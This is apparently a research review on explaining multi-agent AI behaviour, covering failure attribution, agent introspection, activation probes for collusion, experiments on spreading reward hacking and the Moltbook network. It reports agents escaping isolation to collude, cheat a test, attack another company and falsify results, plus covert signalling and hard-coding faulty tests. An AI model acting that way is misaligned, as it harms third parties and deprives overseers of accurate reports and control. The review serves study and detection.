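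Small differences in this table mean little, because the methods used different language models and there are few long logs. Even the same method can score very differently in two papers. Liao and colleagues list an earlier method, CHIEF, as finding the right step in 45.6% of the short logs, but Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues got 25.9% when they ran it with GPT-4o on half of those logs. None of these tests used the strongest language models of late 2026, so a current model might do better. Still, the best methods consistently name the right agent in about 70% of runs, find the right step in roughly half of the short logs and miss it in most of the long ones.

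### Replacing the reader with a graph network

Running a language model over every log is expensive, so *Beyond LLM-Based Reasoning* (Li, Bei and colleagues, 2026) presents AFANet, a program that doesn't use one. AFANet turns a log into a graph with one point for each turn, linking consecutive turns and all turns taken by the same agent. A small neural network passes information along these links, then scores each agent for every type of error. AFANet costs almost nothing to run and can attribute errors to several agents at once.

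The researchers trained AFANet on one collection of failures, AEGIS-Bench, and tested it on unseen runs from the same collection. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the faulty agents and rarely flags agents that were not at fault. AFANet scored 74 out of 100 for identifying the faulty agents, while GPT-4.1 scored 37. On Who&When, which was not used to train AFANet, AFANet scored 38, GPT-4.1 scored 42, and the best language model scored 57.

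AFANet seems to have learned what failures look like in one collection. That could be enough for a company that runs the same agents every day and has many labelled failures. It is less promising for an open population, where new kinds of agent keep arriving and fail in new ways.

### From six agents to a thousand

All these tests concern small teams. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues report averages of about two to six agents per run in three benchmarks. A newer version of Who&When has about 12,000 failed runs, which makes scores more precise but doesn't by itself make the teams larger.

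A thousand agents taking 100 steps each would produce 100,000 steps, about 770 times as many as the longest log in Who&When. DuoTrace would still keep at least 20,000 of them. The benchmarks also depend on agents acting one at a time, so there is always an earliest mistake. In a population, many agents act at once, and their logs may not share a clock.

A more basic difficulty is that each run is labelled with only one cause. Suppose the flying robot reports the wrong position for a victim, and a ground robot assigned to check the report fails to do so. Who&When would label the flying robot as the cause, because correcting its report would have saved the rescue. TraceElephant would label the ground robot, because it assigns the failure to the point where the last chance of recovery is missed. Both rules are reasonable, so a reader with the same understanding of the run could score well on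 one benchmark and badly on the other.

Some collective failures have no decisive error. In the blown-fuse example, correcting any one robot's decision would not have saved the fuse, so by the definition in Who&When, no step caused the failure. An anomaly filter wouldn't help either, because charging a low battery is normal. Even if charging did look unusual, DuoTrace would not single it out, because it compares each step with the average for its run, and all the robots take this step in the same way.

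A language model might still find the cause if it were given a table of charging times and detected that every robot had started at six o'clock. This task differs from finding an agent at fault, and none of these benchmarks measures it. Researchers could measure it in a simulation like *TerraLingua* by secretly changing something that affects all the agents a little, such as how fast food spoils, and asking the Anthropologist what had changed. They would know the right answer, and they could repeat the test with 20, 200 and 2,000 agents to see at what population size the Anthropologist stops finding it.

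## Whether agents' own messages explain what they do together

The AI Anthropologist and the failure-attribution programs analyze agents' records from outside, after the event. But a person can also ask language-model agents what they are doing, which isn't possible with gridworld robots, and the agents explain themselves to one another in messages, plans and notes. If these statements are reliable, a thousand such agents might be easier to explain than three robots trained by reinforcement learning.

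### Agents that a researcher can question

Najarro and colleagues make the strongest case for this view. They argue that researchers who simulate systems usually have to choose between agents that are easy to understand and agents that can do complicated things. A household in Schelling's town follows a rule that fits in a sentence but can only stay or move, while a neural network can do far more but follows a rule nobody can read. Groups of language-model agents seem to avoid this choice because the agents, though complicated, communicate in ordinary language. A researcher can read their messages and ask an agent why it did or didn't act.

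Najarro and colleagues describe six channels of evidence about an agent. They took the first four from an existing framework for studying neural networks and added the last two for agents. Here is how each might apply to a warehouse robot that runs on a language model and has just turned back in an aisle:

| Channel | What the researcher does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Varies the situation and records the response | Test the robot in aisles with one to ten others |
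| Attributional | Finds which inputs or internal parts caused the response | Delete one message from its prompt and see whether it still turns back |
| Concept-based | Looks for recognisable concepts in the network's internal activity | Check whether the network represents the aisle as blocked |
| Mechanistic | Traces the computation step by step | Follow how "blocked" leads to "turn back" |
| Agentic | Reads the agent's reasoning or questions it | Ask the robot why it turned back |
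| Stigmergic | Reads the traces that agents leave in their surroundings | Read a warning that another robot left in a shared file |

An incident in July 2026 showed how much the last two channels can reveal. OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on agents that it meant to keep apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. They worked together on cheating the test, and about 700 joined an attack on another company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning. (METR is an organisation that evaluates AI systems.)

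Three investigators did this in six days at OpenAI. They identified the agents' joint projects and an agent that coordinated many of them. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator. The agents' reasoning showed that they joined the attack, knowing it was outside their task, because they wanted to help the others and expected the results to be useful to everyone. None of the methods described earlier has explained the joint behaviour of so many agents in such detail.

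Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that a model should work out what its user already understands, as a good teacher does, and volunteer explanations during a conversation. An agent in the warehouse might notice that the manager thinks the robots take turns in narrow aisles, and tell her that they don't. Researchers could test whether the conversation helped by measuring how well she predicts the agent's behaviour afterwards.

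Kim and colleagues wrote about understanding a single model, not a population. They acknowledge that a conversation may miss important behaviour and that the method needs a cooperative model, so they recommend inspecting a model's internals when the stakes are high. They also write that "models do not know why they behave as they do", even though their proposal relies on models to explain themselves.

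### What the text leaves out

The OpenAI agents' text was readable in principle, but their messages were full of abbreviations that made little sense without context, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The investigators had to leave much of the analysis to other AI agents, which made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. About 7% of the transcripts contained results that the agents had deliberately falsified, although every case the investigators found was a small test.

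Even complete and genuine reasoning can omit what caused the behaviour. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available language models 498 multiple-choice questions with hints, such as a sign that the user favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. A similar test in 2025 found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Three ways of classifying the same reasoning gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, but this difference is too small to explain so many omissions.

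Agents may not report which good ideas they got from each other. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If agents treat tips from teammates the same way, a researcher who relies on their accounts to trace how an idea spread will miss most of the links.

Agents may also be less candid in their messages than in their private reasoning. In a rough keyword count, Young found that models acknowledged the hint about 87.5% of the time in their private reasoning but only 28.6% of the time in their final answers. An outside observer of an open population will usually see only what agents send one another. METR's investigators also had the private reasoning, so their success is a poor guide to what such an observer could learn.

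Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. They took reasoning that had led to a correct answer, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. With Gemma 2 9B, the altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on harder reasoning tasks. They conclude that models often ignore their written reasoning when a task is easy for them and follow it when the task is hard.

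The result for easy tasks can be interpreted another way, because a model that ignores one false step may still be relying on the true steps before it, as a careful person would. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a clearer problem, in which models write down a mistake and then reach the right answer without writing the correction. In those cases, the text can't be a full account of how the model reached its answer.

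Jia and Mu point out that an agent is in a similar position when it reads another agent's output. Their test could therefore show whether a message changed the recipient's plan, but it would require at least one extra run for each message.

### What models can report about themselves

Questioning an agent directly may reveal things it never wrote down. To test this, researchers need to know the right answer, so they plant a state in the model themselves. In concept injection, they add a pattern of internal activity that represents a concept, such as text in capital letters, and ask the model whether it notices anything unusual. In experiments reported in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), models sometimes named the concept correctly. The paper also warns that apparent introspection is often an illusion and that the test puts models in an unnatural situation.

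Whether a model reports its internal state depends heavily on how it is asked. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), an open model with 32 billion parameters was most likely to answer "no" whether or not researchers had planted a concept. When the prompt explained how a model might detect a planted concept, the model detected 39.9% of them, with hardly any more false alarms. An agent's denial is therefore weak evidence that a state is absent, perhaps partly because a model can have the information and still not report it. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies internal components that influence whether a model reports a planted state at all.

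*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) gives an extreme example. The researchers planted a pain state that changed a model's behaviour. They could still detect the state where the model formed its answer, and they could train the model to name it without error. But when they simply asked the model about the state, in many different ways, it almost never reported it more often than in control conditions, and the largest excess was 2.2 percentage points.

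A model can also report correctly on itself without introspection. One study found that a model could correctly state its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), later work showed that the model's answers followed the style of the text it had just written, not the setting itself. Anyone reading that text could have made the same guess. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews several experiments of this kind, calls the overall evidence mixed.

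This suggests a simple check for anyone who wants to interview a thousand agents. A researcher could take a sample of them, give each agent's full history to a fresh copy of the same model, and ask the copy to explain the agent's behaviour. If the copy explains it as well as the agent does, the interviews add nothing to reading the logs.

### Honest answers that miss the pattern

Suppose every agent could report its reasons perfectly. If the manager asked the 256 robots that blew the fuse why they were charging, each would truthfully say that its battery was low. None would mention the shared start time, because it was not one of any robot's reasons for charging.

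Agents can miss the group's overall pattern even when they can see all of its work. *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which 25 language-model agents each controlled a patch of 20 by 20 pixels on a shared canvas. They could all see the full canvas and were told to do something together. Each agent drew a coherent pattern and gave a sophisticated justification for it, but the canvas as a whole was an incoherent collage. The 25 justifications would explain every patch but not why the agents failed to draw anything together.

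In the naming game, the models thought they were playing against a single partner, so they could hardly have reported that they were helping to form a convention. More generally, *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that effects on a population build up over many small exchanges, and each agent takes part in only a few of them.

The OpenAI agents' messages explained their joint behaviour well because the agents were carrying out shared plans, which they had to describe to recruit others and divide the work. Messages are much less informative when coordination doesn't require discussion. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) examined environments where agents came to collude without being instructed to. In one of them, the transcripts mentioned the coordination in only 2 of 229 episodes.

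Even METR's investigators don't know why a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. The cause may well have been in the system that ran the agents, in which case even an honest agent could not have reported it.

### Reading the agents' internal activity

Researchers can avoid relying on what agents say by examining their activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it turns an input into an output. This is also possible for agents that don't use language. Poupart and colleagues recommend it for teams trained by reinforcement learning because it works on networks that are already trained, without redesigning them or replacing them with simpler models. Unlike the 2022 method, a method that measures which parts of the input matter most could show that the flying robot's decision to hover depends on nearby walls.

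Poupart and colleagues also suggest, mostly as future research, grouping agents whose networks work in similar ways and comparing the internal patterns behind learned signals to find messages with the same meaning. They warn that existing methods can produce illusions and are often of limited use for predicting what a network will do.

Researchers have already compared the activations of several language-model agents in one group. Rose and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on discussions in which they had instructed some agents to collude. They tested the probes on a card game in which one player secretly signals to another through innocent-looking remarks. For each of four models, the best method had a 0.99 to 1.00 chance of ranking a random run with collusion above a random run without it, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Claude Sonnet, reading only the transcripts, caught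 11 of 20 cases even after seeing examples from the discussions. However, the probes worked only partly when agents colluded without instructions.

*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) uses a tool that converts a model's activations into words the model is disposed to say. For 86% of colluding agents, these included words for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse just before they replied, compared with 33% of the same agents under honest instructions. In the card game, swapping the receiving agent's internal codes for "hot" and "negative" made it misread 57% of negative signals as hot, up from 2%. Swapping random pairs of words had no such effect, so the agent was using these codes to read the signal.

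Their detection method needs no labelled examples of collusion. It breaks each agent's activations down into words and gives each word a share, z. For four agents, it scores how strongly agents 1 and 2 share a word that the others don't:

r₁₂ = g₁₂ − (g₁₃ + g₁₄ + g₂₃ + g₂₄) / 4, where gᵢⱼ = √(zᵢzⱼ)

Suppose the word "conceal" has a share of 4% in agents 1 and 2 and 1% in agents 3 and 4. Then g₁₂ is 4% and each of the other four terms is 2%, so the score is 2%. If all four agents had a share of 4%, the score would be zero. The method averages each pair's scores over words and turns, then flags the pair with the highest average.

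This comparison makes sense only if the agents run on the same model, so that the same internal pattern means the same thing in each. The method also assumes that honest agents have the same role. It scored 0.92 in discussions that fit these assumptions, but only 0.52 when the agents had different roles, such as a developer and three reviewers. Those tests also observed each agent just once, which may account for part of the drop.

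Inspecting a large population takes less work when its agents share a model, because researchers can build one tool that turns the model's activations into words and use it on every agent. About 95% of the agents in the OpenAI incident ran on a single model, so one such tool could have covered nearly all of them. But METR's investigators had no access to that model, and observers of open populations will often lack access too.

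Comparing agents gets harder as the number of pairs grows. If one innocent pair in 10,000 looks suspicious by chance, a population of 1,000 agents will produce about 50 false alarms. Larger groups of colluders would be even harder to find.

Inspecting an agent's network also doesn't explain how agents interact. A perfect reading of one network could explain why that agent responds as it does in the naming game, but researchers would still have to work out how the agents' responses combine in a group of a given size.

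### Checking one channel against another

Najarro and colleagues accept that agents' statements can be deceptive or incomplete, and respond by combining evidence from several channels. This is sensible, but how much it helps depends on whether the channels fail independently. Two channels that each mislead in 20% of cases will both mislead in only 4% if their failures are independent. If they fail in the same cases, the second channel adds no protection.

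An agent's reasoning, messages, notes and answers to questions all come from the same language model, so they are likely to share its blind spots. Agreement between agents has the same weakness if they are copies of one model.

Experiments provide more independent evidence. If a robot says it turned back because the aisle was crowded, its activations represent crowding, and it continues down the aisle when researchers clear it, the explanation is probably right. Kim and colleagues suggest a version of this experiment in which researchers talk to a model while altering its internals. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with changes it did not control.

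Disagreement between sources of evidence can be just as useful as agreement. The model did not report the planted pain state, but the researchers could find it in the model's activations and behaviour. Similarly, a difference between an agent's private reasoning and its messages could show an investigator where to look more closely.

But even if every channel agreed about every robot in the warehouse, the manager might still not understand the afternoon slowdown. She would know that robots turn back when aisles are crowded, but not whether turning back relieves the crowding or moves it to the next aisle and makes the slowdown worse. She could build a simulation from the robots' confirmed reasons and see whether the slowdown appears. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) points out that even if it does, a different mechanism could be at work in reality. The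 real slowdown might come from a delivery schedule that the robots have no information about.

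## Experiments on populations, and what remains when they are impossible

The warehouse manager can look for the cause of the slowdown without understanding every robot's reasons. If she has a simulator that runs the robots' real software, she can simulate an ordinary afternoon several times, then several more times with only the delivery schedule changed. If the slowdown disappears, the schedule helped to cause it, which she could not have learned by questioning the robots.

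### Changing one condition for every agent

The copies differ only in their schedule and in chance, so the manager needs enough copies to average out the random variation. Suppose deliveries run 40 minutes late on a typical simulated afternoon, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes between afternoons. With n copies of each schedule, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 10 × √(2/n) minutes. For eight copies of each, that is 5 minutes, which is small enough to detect a 15-minute improvement.

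The number of robots doesn't appear in this formula, so a larger population doesn't by itself require more runs, although each run takes more resources.

These experiments can also find causes that attribution misses, such as the shared start time that blew the fuse. TerraLingua used the same logic when it hid the notes from every agent in some runs.

### Seventeen experiments on cheating

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) applied this approach to agents that write software. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, such as one that requires 2 + 2 to equal 5, so correct code always failed. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by adding a special rule for that sum, which the instructions forbade.

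In most experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with each submission labelled accepted or rejected. Vaid wrote down the predictions, sample size and planned analysis before each of the 17 experiments, which makes it harder to pick out flattering comparisons afterwards. The total of 20,111 agents counts each agent once for every round it worked, so the number of separate agents is closer to 12,000.

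In one experiment where teams built up their own records, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison alone doesn't prove that the cheat spread, because some problems may be easier to cheat on, which would make both the first cheater and its teammates more likely to cheat.

Vaid therefore planted records and changed one thing at a time. Adding a single accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 44% to 96% for the main model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Other experiments kept the cheat the same and changed only the text around it:

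| Change | Cheating without the change | Cheating with the change |
|---|---|---|
| Add a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| Remove the "accepted" and "rejected" labels | 96% | 88% |
| Remove the sentence explaining that code which passes the tests is accepted | 96% | 81% |
| Add a note that the test was known to be faulty | 95% | 81% |
| Add a teammate's warning in the chat (cheat unlabelled) | 64% | 21% |

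The line about the audit caused the fall from 96% to 68%, because the two groups otherwise differed only by chance. We can conclude this without knowing how the model processes the line. The effect looks larger as an odds ratio, the measure Vaid often reports. The odds of cheating fell from 24:1 to about 2:1, a ratio of about 11, although 68% of the agents still cheated.

### Permission or method

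An accepted cheat could influence an agent by suggesting that the team tolerates cheating, or by providing code that works. In their written reasoning, agents often cited the acceptance as their reason for copying, which points to the first explanation. Vaid gives the label experiments more weight than these statements, because written reasoning can omit what caused a model's behaviour.

Only 6% of agents cheated when the record was empty and nothing mentioned acceptance. When agents saw the cheat with neither labels nor the sentence about acceptance, 64% copied it. When they read the sentence but saw no cheat, 44% cheated, though these agents also worked alone, while those in the 6% group worked in teams. Permission to cheat and an example of how to do it can therefore each lead to a lot of cheating without the other. Someone who relied on the agents' stated reasons would probably have overestimated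 the effect of permission and expected agents not to copy a cheat labelled as rejected. In a separate test, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated.

Vaid also looked for a representation of permission in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (explicit permission to cheat), the activity scored 0.49 after an accepted cheat and 0.35 after an unlabelled one. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this result adds only a little to the label experiments.

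### Twelve networks of 256 agents

To study a larger group, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running on gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent could see the unlabelled code that its six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents submitted honest code, which left 191 agents free to choose. Vaid varied whether the honest agents posted warnings, and whether an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of each other.

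The effect of the warnings is an experimental result. After three further rounds, 12% of agents were cheating in the networks with warnings, compared with 30% in the others. But agents in the same network influence one another, so the effective sample size is closer to the number of networks than to the number of agents. The published counts imply four networks of each kind. Even if every network with warnings had less cheating than every network without them, chance alone would produce that split one time in 70. The arrangement of the links had a smaller apparent effect (34% in random networks, 26% in clustered ones), and Vaid acknowledges that the design had little power to detect such an effect.

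Vaid also reports that 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This is only a correlation, because apart from the planted cheater, nobody decided which agents would have cheating neighbours. Such agents were more common in later rounds and in networks without warnings, where an agent was more likely to cheat anyway. Influence can also run in the other direction, because if an agent cheats first and its neighbour copies it, the first agent will count as having a cheating neighbour in the next round.

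Some agents clearly cheated for reasons other than copying. In the first round after the planted cheat, about 21 of the 191 agents (11%) in the networks without warnings cheated. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of these agents had probably not seen a cheat. Vaid investigated this in another experiment, where 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test and none cheated after seeing an empty record. Copying probably still explains much of the 44%, because the same model often copied unlabelled cheats in the planted records, but the networks alone can't show how much.

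On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Judging from the counts, this seems to have been a different problem given to four of the 12 networks rather than a later task for agents that had already cheated. If so, all the evidence that cheating spreads through large networks comes from one programming problem. The main article doesn't explain why no agents cheated on the second problem.

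Vaid tested separately whether the habit carries over to new work. Of agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so the habit mostly disappeared.

### Many agents, few questions

The results also depend on the model. When the record contained an accepted cheat, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, while every OpenAI model Vaid tested cheated more. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so these results don't reliably rank the companies. We also can't tell from these networks how far cheating would spread if half the agents ran on Opus 5.5.

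One condition can also change the effect of another. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied an accepted one. Someone who tested warnings only with unlabelled cheats would greatly overestimate how well they work with accepted ones. Testing every combination of ten yes/no conditions would take 1,024 versions of the experiment. At 84 agents per version, that is about 86,000 agents, more than four times Vaid's total, for one model and one kind of task.

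Population experiments therefore work well with large numbers of agents, but each set answers only a few questions. Vaid acknowledges that every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and that most of the experiments began with a planted cheat. Someone also has to suspect that a condition has an effect before testing it. The manager, for example, would not have changed the delivery schedule unless she already thought it might matter.

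### A population nobody can rerun

Najarro and colleagues distinguish closed experiments from populations "in the wild", where researchers no longer control the environment. A well-documented example of the latter is Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026. AI agents post, comment and vote there, and people are only supposed to watch.

*The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that collected public activity without taking part. The program gathered 2.6 million posts and 1.2 million comments in 78 days. No earlier study in this area had records of so many independently run agents, but the records have large gaps.

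The program could collect at most 36,000 posts a day. That was enough for a typical day in March or April, when agents wrote about 20,000. On 9 February, the day the population behaved most unusually, agents wrote 371,085 posts and the program collected less than 10% of them, making that day's record the least complete.

Comments are even less complete. Only 23.8% of the posts that reported having comments have any in the archive. A random sample of comments would be enough to estimate how many are spam, but it would distort measures of who interacts with whom. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used a separate collection and found that when one agent commented on another's post, the other returned the comment only 1.09% of the time, compared with the usual 20% to 30% in human networks. But Li had only 11.6% of all comments. If each link between agents had the same independent 11.6% chance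 of being in the data, a true rate of about 9% would look like 1%. Li did not sample comments at random, so 9% is not an estimate of the true rate, but missing records could explain much of the gap with human networks.

The archive also doesn't list which language model an agent runs on, so nobody can use it to look for differences like the one between Claude Opus 5.5 and the OpenAI models. Nor does it show which posts an agent read, so a researcher studying how an idea spread on Moltbook has to guess who was exposed to it, whereas Vaid knew exactly which code each agent could see. Gautam and colleagues withheld the list of who follows whom because it might reveal which agents belong to the same person. Membership also changed constantly, and 28.5% of the agents posted only once.

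Observation can still support some firm conclusions. Li found that four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in the first part of the study, almost all on a single day. When two of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Independent agents would be very unlikely to follow this pattern, so someone was probably coordinating the accounts.

It is harder to establish why ordinary agents respond as they do. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that posts with potentially risky instructions received more replies that enforced norms, and presents this as evidence of selective social regulation. The instructions may have prompted the replies, or such posts may have appeared more often in communities where agents criticise everything. A researcher could find out by posting pairs of messages that differ only in the instruction, but this would add risky instructions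 to a network that other people's agents are reading.

### Agents and the people behind them

Moltbook became famous because its agents seemed to found a religion, discuss their own consciousness and declare hostility to humanity. The agents' behavior can't explain these events if people wrote the posts. About 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed to have, and a security flaw let anyone post as any agent. Even agents that post without prompting follow configuration files that people write, so a harmful post needn't reflect the agent's own intentions, as *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out.

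Li used the timing of posts to try to separate autonomous agents from those influenced by people. The agents' software wakes them at regular intervals, usually of four hours or more, whereas a person can prompt an agent at any moment. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average. Gaps of 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours give about 0.2, and gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give 1.3. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by people. Of the agents that had posted often enough to classify, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were influenced and the rest were unclear. These agents made up only 18% of all authors.

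The method probably misses many autonomous agents, because an agent wakes on schedule but then decides whether to post. If it posts with probability p each time it wakes, Li's measure is √(1 − p). An agent that posts half the times it wakes would score 0.71 and be classed as unclear, even if nobody had touched it since setup. To be classed as autonomous, it would have to post more than three-quarters of the times it wakes.

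Li had no agents whose true status was known, so the main check was an accidental experiment. A security breach forced Moltbook offline (for 44 hours according to Li, although the times in the paper are almost 68 hours apart), and afterwards people had to reconnect their agents. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the authors who posted had irregular timing, which Li takes as confirmation that agents run by people returned first. Elsewhere, Li attributes a high share of regular agents in the three days after the restart to those agents resuming before people did. The two figures cover different periods and can both be correct, but the explanations conflict, so the shutdown only weakly supports the method.

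Li also traced six viral themes to the first agent that posted about each. None of the six agents was clearly autonomous, but only four could be classified. Since only 15.3% of classifiable agents count as autonomous, four chosen at random would include no autonomous agents about half the time. The timing evidence therefore doesn't establish that people started these themes, though they may well have, especially given the open database.

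Researchers even disagree about daily rhythms in the same archive. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) finds clear daily patterns in the first nine days and attributes them to the time zones of the people running the agents. Gautam and colleagues find nearly even activity around the clock over all 78 days and attribute it to automation. Both may be right if people were more involved at the start. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) is more cautious, acknowledging that some accounts may be human and limiting its conclusions to text that looks as if an agent wrote it.

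### Comparisons that are still possible

Researchers can rule out some explanations without rerunning a population. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) measured weekly how varied each Moltbook agent's posts were, on a scale where 0 means identical texts and two unrelated human posts score about 0.89. Agents averaged 0.49, and their scores fell by about 0.013 a week during their first four weeks.

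A change to the whole network, such as a new language model or a fashionable topic, could have caused this fall. Lai and colleagues therefore compared agents of different ages in the same calendar week, since any such change would affect all of them. Variety still fell by about 0.010 for each week of age, and the decline appeared in groups that had joined at different times. This is good evidence that agents become more repetitive as they get older, but it doesn't show why they do.

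One possible reason is how people manage their agents, which the posts don't show. Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 of these people and surveyed 53. About 94% of those surveyed had changed their agent's setup, and no public record shows those changes. Among people whose agents wrote varied posts, 69% judged their agent partly by originality, compared with 39% of the others. The study is observational, as Lai and colleagues note, so valuing originality may lead people to create more varied agents, or having a varied agent may lead them to value originality.

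Researchers can also run experiments with their own agents inside an open population. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) put agents with different personalities, language models and rules on Moltbook. Under one set of rules, agents were supposed to do nothing when in doubt. Comparing such agents can show how a rule affects an agent among agents run by other people, but not what would happen if every agent on Moltbook followed the rule, because the other agents would then be different too.

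Sometimes the necessary records exist but belong to different organisations. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes how an agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face could reconstruct what the agent did on its systems, and OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in one of its tests. The source of the attack became clear only when the two investigations connected. An open population could involve thousands of organisations, many with reasons not to share their records.

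### Five months to explain one afternoon

Financial regulators faced a similar task after the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and then quickly recovered. Much of the trading was automated. The regulators had advantages that nobody studying Moltbook has. For example, they could legally demand records, and account numbers identified each trader.

Even so, the work was slow. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the US regulators the CFTC and SEC, called reconstructing a few hours of trading "an enormous undertaking", partly because firms and exchanges did not keep their data in a standard form. The SEC alone had more than 100 people working on the investigation, according to City A.M.'s *SEC continues to hunt for 6 May flash crash cause*. They examined trades in 19 billion shares and, according to Euromoney's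 *FX comment* (2010), the best prices for over 7,800 securities on every exchange in every millisecond. After 12 days, they had six working hypotheses and no established cause. The SEC (2010) released the final joint report on 1 October, nearly five months after the crash.

The final report traced the crash to a sale of 75,000 E-mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index, on a day when investors were already nervous. A mutual fund company had set a program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within moments, bought some of the contracts at first and then began trading them among themselves. In 14 seconds, they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to a passage quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. This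 trading counted as volume, so for every 1,000 contracts the traders exchanged among themselves, the fund's program would sell about 90 more, even though no new buyers had arrived.

This explanation describes groups of traders and how their rules interacted. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses the same market's records and sorts more than 15,000 accounts into six groups by how much they traded and how large a position they built up. The 16 high-frequency accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts combined, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

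They also found that these traders responded to price changes the same way during the crash as on the three days before. In an earlier version, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that the traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. Both findings can be true, because a trading rule that is harmless on an ordinary day can do damage when there is a very large seller and few buyers. Someone who looked only for programs that behaved unusually would have missed the high-frequency traders' part in the crash.

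### What stayed in dispute

More data could settle some of the disagreements. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund's program never submitted orders that would execute immediately, but Kirilenko and colleagues cite a later study of the fund's trades, which found that half of its orders were of this kind.

The role of the sale was harder to settle. CME, the exchange that runs the E-mini market, objected that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was selling. In the same reply, quoted in Misunderstood Finance (2010), CME added that market sentiment was evident well before the sale began. The regulators noted in their preliminary report that this trader and others had made similarly large sales before. The sale was therefore not enough to cause a crash by itself, but it may have been enough on a day with so few buyers.

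An experiment could test this by rerunning the afternoon many times, with and without the sale. The regulators had only one afternoon to study, and Kirilenko and colleagues decline to draw causal conclusions from how prices and traders' positions moved together, because each affects the other. The closest thing to an intervention was an automatic five-second pause in E-mini trading, after which prices stabilised and began to recover. The pause may have stopped the fall, but the exchange's system triggers a pause only when prices are about to fall sharply, so there was no similar moment without one for comparison.

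After the crash, the SEC proposed a consolidated audit trail, a single system to track orders and trades across all US exchanges, which The Fiscal Times reported would cost an estimated $4 billion. It would have saved the investigators much of the work of collecting and matching records, but it could not have shown whether prices would have crashed without the sale.
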